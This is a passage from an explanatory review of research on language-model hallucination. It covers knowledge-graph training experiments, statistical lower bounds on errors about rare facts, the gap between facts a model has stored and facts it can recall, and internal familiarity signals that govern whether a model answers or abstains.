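When a commercial model gets a birth date wrong, outsiders usually can't tell whether the date was in its training text. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, removed that uncertainty by training models from scratch on entries from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. Each entry links a subject to an object through a relation, such as an album to one of its tracks. The models, which had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters, saw each entry once in every pass through the data. The researchers tested them by supplying a subject and a relation, and counted an answer as a hallucination if the training data didn't contain it for that pair.

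On a fixed dataset, larger models and longer training produced fewer hallucinations. A model needed at least 20 passes through the data to get close to the lowest rate for its size. Adding facts raised the rate, because the model had more to memorize. On the smallest dataset, of about 6.5 million facts, the largest and longest-trained model still gave false answers about 5 percent of the time. This model was roughly ten times as large as the usual rules for efficient training recommend for that much data.

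Lack of space is unlikely to explain that last 5 percent. The model had about 250 parameters for each fact, so even at 1 bit per parameter it had room for about 250 bits, and a birth date takes only 16. Most of the errors seem to have come from sampling. When the researchers lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the error rate fell to about 1.5 percent. But for questions with several right answers, such as who wrote a paper, the model gave fewer of them at temperature 0.

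Every model hallucinated at least half the time on facts outside the training data, and very long training eventually made this worse. The training data contained no examples of declining to answer, so the models always answered.

Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to pick out the false answers, and these did worse on the larger models' output. Part of the reason is simply that the larger models made fewer errors. Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of false answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of true ones:

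| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| False answers per 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
| False answers flagged | 400 | 40 |
| True answers flagged | 25 | about 48 |
| Share of flagged answers that are false | 94% | about 46% |

The detector tells true from false equally well in both cases, but more than half of its warnings about the large model are false alarms. The researchers measured detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the table's last row over stricter and looser settings. The table shows that this measure depends on how often the model hallucinates, although the researchers write that it doesn't. Their result is good evidence that a large model's errors are harder to find in practice, but weaker evidence that each error looks more like a correct answer. The second claim has better support from Tan and colleagues, who found that larger models repeat the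 same wrong answer in a greater share of their errors.

### Facts that follow no pattern

A model can't know a birthday that its training text never gives, even with unlimited storage. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make errors on such facts at a rate that can be estimated from its training text.

Suppose a training text gives birthdays ten times: Albert Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two minor chemists once each. We can estimate the chance that the next birthday in similar text belongs to somebody new by removing each mention in turn and checking whether the other nine include the same person. They do for Einstein and Curie but not for the chemists. Two of the ten mentions are therefore new to the rest of the text, which suggests a 20 percent chance that the next one will be new too. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan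 Turing. Kalai and colleagues call the 20 percent the singleton rate. It is a share of mentions; the share of people who appear only once is 50 percent.

For a person who isn't in the text, all 365 dates are equally plausible, so a guess is wrong 364 times in 365. If the model answers every question, it will be wrong about 19.9 percent of the time (0.20 × 364/365).

To prove this for any base model, the researchers relate writing to a simpler task, sorting statements into true and false. Half of the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. The model can act as the sorter if the tester accepts every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. The researchers show that

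error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (true statements / false statements) − δ

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the share of the training text that they make up. A model can't sort birthdays that it has never encountered, so it must also get them wrong when it writes. Combining this with the Good–Turing estimate gives a bound that holds with at least 99 percent probability:

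error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula s is the singleton rate, E is the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. With s = 20 percent, E = 364 and δ = 0, the bound works out as follows:

| Training examples | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | No guarantee (the bound is negative) |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |

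The researchers also describe a calibrated model whose error rate would be at most about 20.1 percent with 100 million examples, so the bound is close to the best possible for a text of that size.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so making a model larger without changing its training text doesn't lower it. More text would help only if it repeated the rare birthdays faster than it introduced new ones. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the bound, by Kalai and Vempala, can stop guaranteeing any errors once the collection of text is large enough. The newer bound's error terms shrink or stay the same as N grows, so it gives less reason to expect that more data would solve the problem.

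The proof makes several assumptions:

- The right answers are random and unrelated to each other.
- The training text contains no errors, and there is only one way to write each answer.
- Users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them.
- The model is well calibrated, so δ is small.

The first assumption suits birthdays but not every kind of fact. Hron and colleagues' best models were right about nearly half of the facts they hadn't trained on, presumably because many answers were easier to guess than a date. Errors in the training text would probably raise the error rate, and so would asking more often about obscure people, as many recall probes do.

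Because the bound assumes calibration, a model can escape it by abstaining. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts ordinary text very badly, so δ is large and the bound guarantees nothing. The same is true of a model that answers from a fixed list of facts and otherwise abstains. Initial training pushes δ toward zero through the kind of easy correction that Nakkiran and colleagues describe, but post-training can teach the model to abstain.

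*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), an experimental study of the earlier bound, concludes that with realistic amounts of data only the singleton rate and miscalibration matter much. It also notes that good calibration, though usually desirable, can force a model to give some probability to false statements.

### Facts a model has stored but can't recall

Sometimes a model has stored a fact and still gets the question wrong. Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, the test of Wikipedia facts described earlier, to separate these cases from facts that the model never stored. A fact counts as stored, or "encoded", if the model can continue the original text correctly, and as known if it can answer the four ordinary questions. The model replies eight times to each request and passes if more than half of the replies graded correct or incorrect are correct. The results sort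 the 2,150 facts into five groups:

| Group | Stored? | Known without reasoning? | Known with reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Recall with reasoning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest of the 13 models tested, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent without written reasoning, and still 11 to 12 percent with it.

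Most of these failures were wrong answers rather than abstentions. Fewer than 5 percent of replies were too vague to grade, could not be verified or left the question unanswered. The figures apply to models instructed to give only the answer, and the models might have abstained more often under other instructions.

The direction of the question also matters. Wikipedia names the band Oasis before the club where it played its first show, so asking where Oasis first played follows the order of the text. Asking which band played its first show at that club reverses it. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it had stored when the question followed the text and 74 percent when the question reversed it. But when the researchers offered a choice of answers, reversed questions were no harder for any of the models, so the models could recognize the right answer even when they couldn't produce it.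 Biographical probes mostly use the easier direction, because they supply a name and ask for a date or an employer.

When models built to reason wrote out their reasoning, they recovered roughly half of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, but at most about a fifth of the facts they hadn't stored. This suggests that the storage test measures a real difference between the two groups of facts. Reasoning helped most with rare facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall of stored facts by 20 points for the least-viewed pages and 11 points for the most-viewed.

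The four Gemma 3 models give the best comparison by size. The larger ones had stored far more of the facts, but recall failures made up a growing share of their errors. With reasoning, recall failures still peaked at 33 percent of all facts, down from 40 percent without it.

Some of that growth was unavoidable, because the smallest model had stored at most 15 percent of the facts and couldn't have stored but failed to recall more than that. The figures show that models often fail to recall facts they have stored, but not that larger models are worse at retrieving them.

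### When a familiar name leads to an invented answer

A model that can't recall a fact could still abstain. Internal signals that respond to how familiar a name is partly determine whether it does.

To find these signals, Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labeled a name as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate signals, to find those that appeared almost only with known names or almost only with unknown ones. The clearest signals were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of subject. For example, a signal for known names appeared with "Michael Jordan", and one for unknown names appeared with the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

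Strengthening these signals made the chat models decline questions or invent answers. The researchers had found the signals in the base models, so post-training seems to have used what was already there. When they removed the "unknown" signal from the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it declined far fewer questions about unknown names. The same signal also weakens the attention that normally retrieves details about a subject.

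Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions by default. Anthropic tested this by asking it about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. The model declined to answer, but when the researchers artificially activated the signals for a known answer, it said that he plays chess.

The same thing can happen without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. For a less well-known researcher, it responded that it couldn't name a paper with confidence. Karpathy's name had partly activated the signals for a known answer, and suppressing them enough made the model decline to name a paper.

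Larger models might be expected to judge familiarity better, but even small ones can do it well. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models on famous, obscure and invented names. At every size, their internal activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. Their answers about 42 famous athletes were much less reliable:

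| Parameters | Athletes answered correctly, strict grading | Athletes answered correctly, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

Under strict grading, all five replies about an athlete had to be correct. Small models often identified the person correctly but then invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The strict figures are probably somewhat too low, because the strict judge also failed some replies that the length limit cut short. The 7-billion-parameter model is also an imperfect comparison, because its developers made it by shrinking a larger model.

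The models almost never acted on the signal. Among 2,520 replies about famous, obscure and invented athletes, Brzezinka found only two refusals and one hedged answer. Post-training the models to use the signal might therefore prevent many invented facts about unknown people. It would help less with famous people, because the signal shows whether a name is familiar, not whether the next detail is correct. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* offers an explanation. Internal signals mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on what it has learned about the subject, and it can do that and still give a wrong answer.

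In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why models can answer despite a signal to abstain. Just before a model began its reply, they compared its score for the most likely opening of an answer with its score for the most likely opening of an abstention. About 98 percent of the time, the higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the answer score equaled or exceeded the abstention score for 27 percent of questions that had no answer. The share ranged from 11 percent for a Qwen model to 41 percent for a Gemma model.

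The researchers traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small part of each model, typically about 5 percent of its attention heads and MLPs. Components in earlier layers pushed toward answering, and others in later layers pushed toward abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse the earlier push. A small program trained on the activity of these components made the right choice 12 percentage points more often than the models did, so the models contained relevant information that they weren't using. Larger models in a family were generally better at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. But two of the three question sets tested reading or reasoning from supplied text, so the percentages may not apply to questions about obscure people.

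Fame alone doesn't explain why models pick the wrong person. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, models choosing between two scientists made fewer errors when the wrong one was more famous. The error rate fell from 13.5 to 8.2 percent for one GPT configuration and from 34.2 to 17.4 percent for one Claude configuration. Perhaps the models knew enough about the famous scientist to rule that person out. The paper attributes the errors to specific associations instead, such as a link between a scientist and an institution or award. The Karpathy error fits this explanation, since he and the paper in that example are well known in the same field.

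A larger model will recognize more names, including those of many people about whom it has learned few other facts. Increasing model size may therefore shift this kind of error toward more obscure people without removing it. This would fit the results of *KGHaluBench*, where the larger models were much better at identifying a subject but improved less on the details.

### Is storage or recall the limit?

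Li treats factual recall as a measure of storage, which grows with the number of parameters. Calderon and colleagues find that leading models have already stored nearly every fact tested and that the main problem is recall. These conclusions seem to conflict, but the two studies tested very different facts:

| | WikiProfile | Incompressible Knowledge Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Wikipedia pages | Mainly Wikidata, academic databases and questions written by GPT-5 |
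| Selection | Details with one clear answer that a web search could confirm | Seven levels of difficulty, set by which models could answer |
| Hardest facts | Details from the least-viewed fifth of pages | Places such as Tadekho Hill and researchers with 10 to 50 citations |
| Test for storage | The model continues the original text | None, only ordinary questions |

Even the rarest facts in WikiProfile come from Wikipedia, which most developers probably include in their training text. Li's hardest level contains only questions that none of his six reference models could answer, and many of the facts they test may have appeared only a few times in training, if at all. Leading models have therefore quite possibly stored nearly all of the facts in WikiProfile but few of those in Li's hardest level.

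WikiProfile also shows that storage limits the smaller models, since the smallest Gemma 3 model had failed to store 85 percent of the facts. Whether storage or retrieval is the limit therefore depends on both the model and the fact. A small model may not have stored a detail from Wikipedia, while a large one may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. Even the large model may not have stored facts about a researcher with 20 citations.

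A model can have enough space for a fact and still fail to store it. At 2 bits per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model could store 54 billion bits, almost four times what Allen-Zhu and Li consider enough for English Wikipedia and textbooks. Yet it failed to store 23 percent of the WikiProfile facts, probably because they appeared too rarely among too much other text, as in the experiments with 100 appearances and useless text.

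Li's results don't show how much recall matters for the most obscure facts, because a model could get an ordinary question wrong either because it never stored the fact or because it couldn't recall it. Better recall could explain some of the improvement he finds with size. Giving models the original text that precedes each of his obscure facts, as Calderon and colleagues did with Wikipedia, would help separate these two causes.
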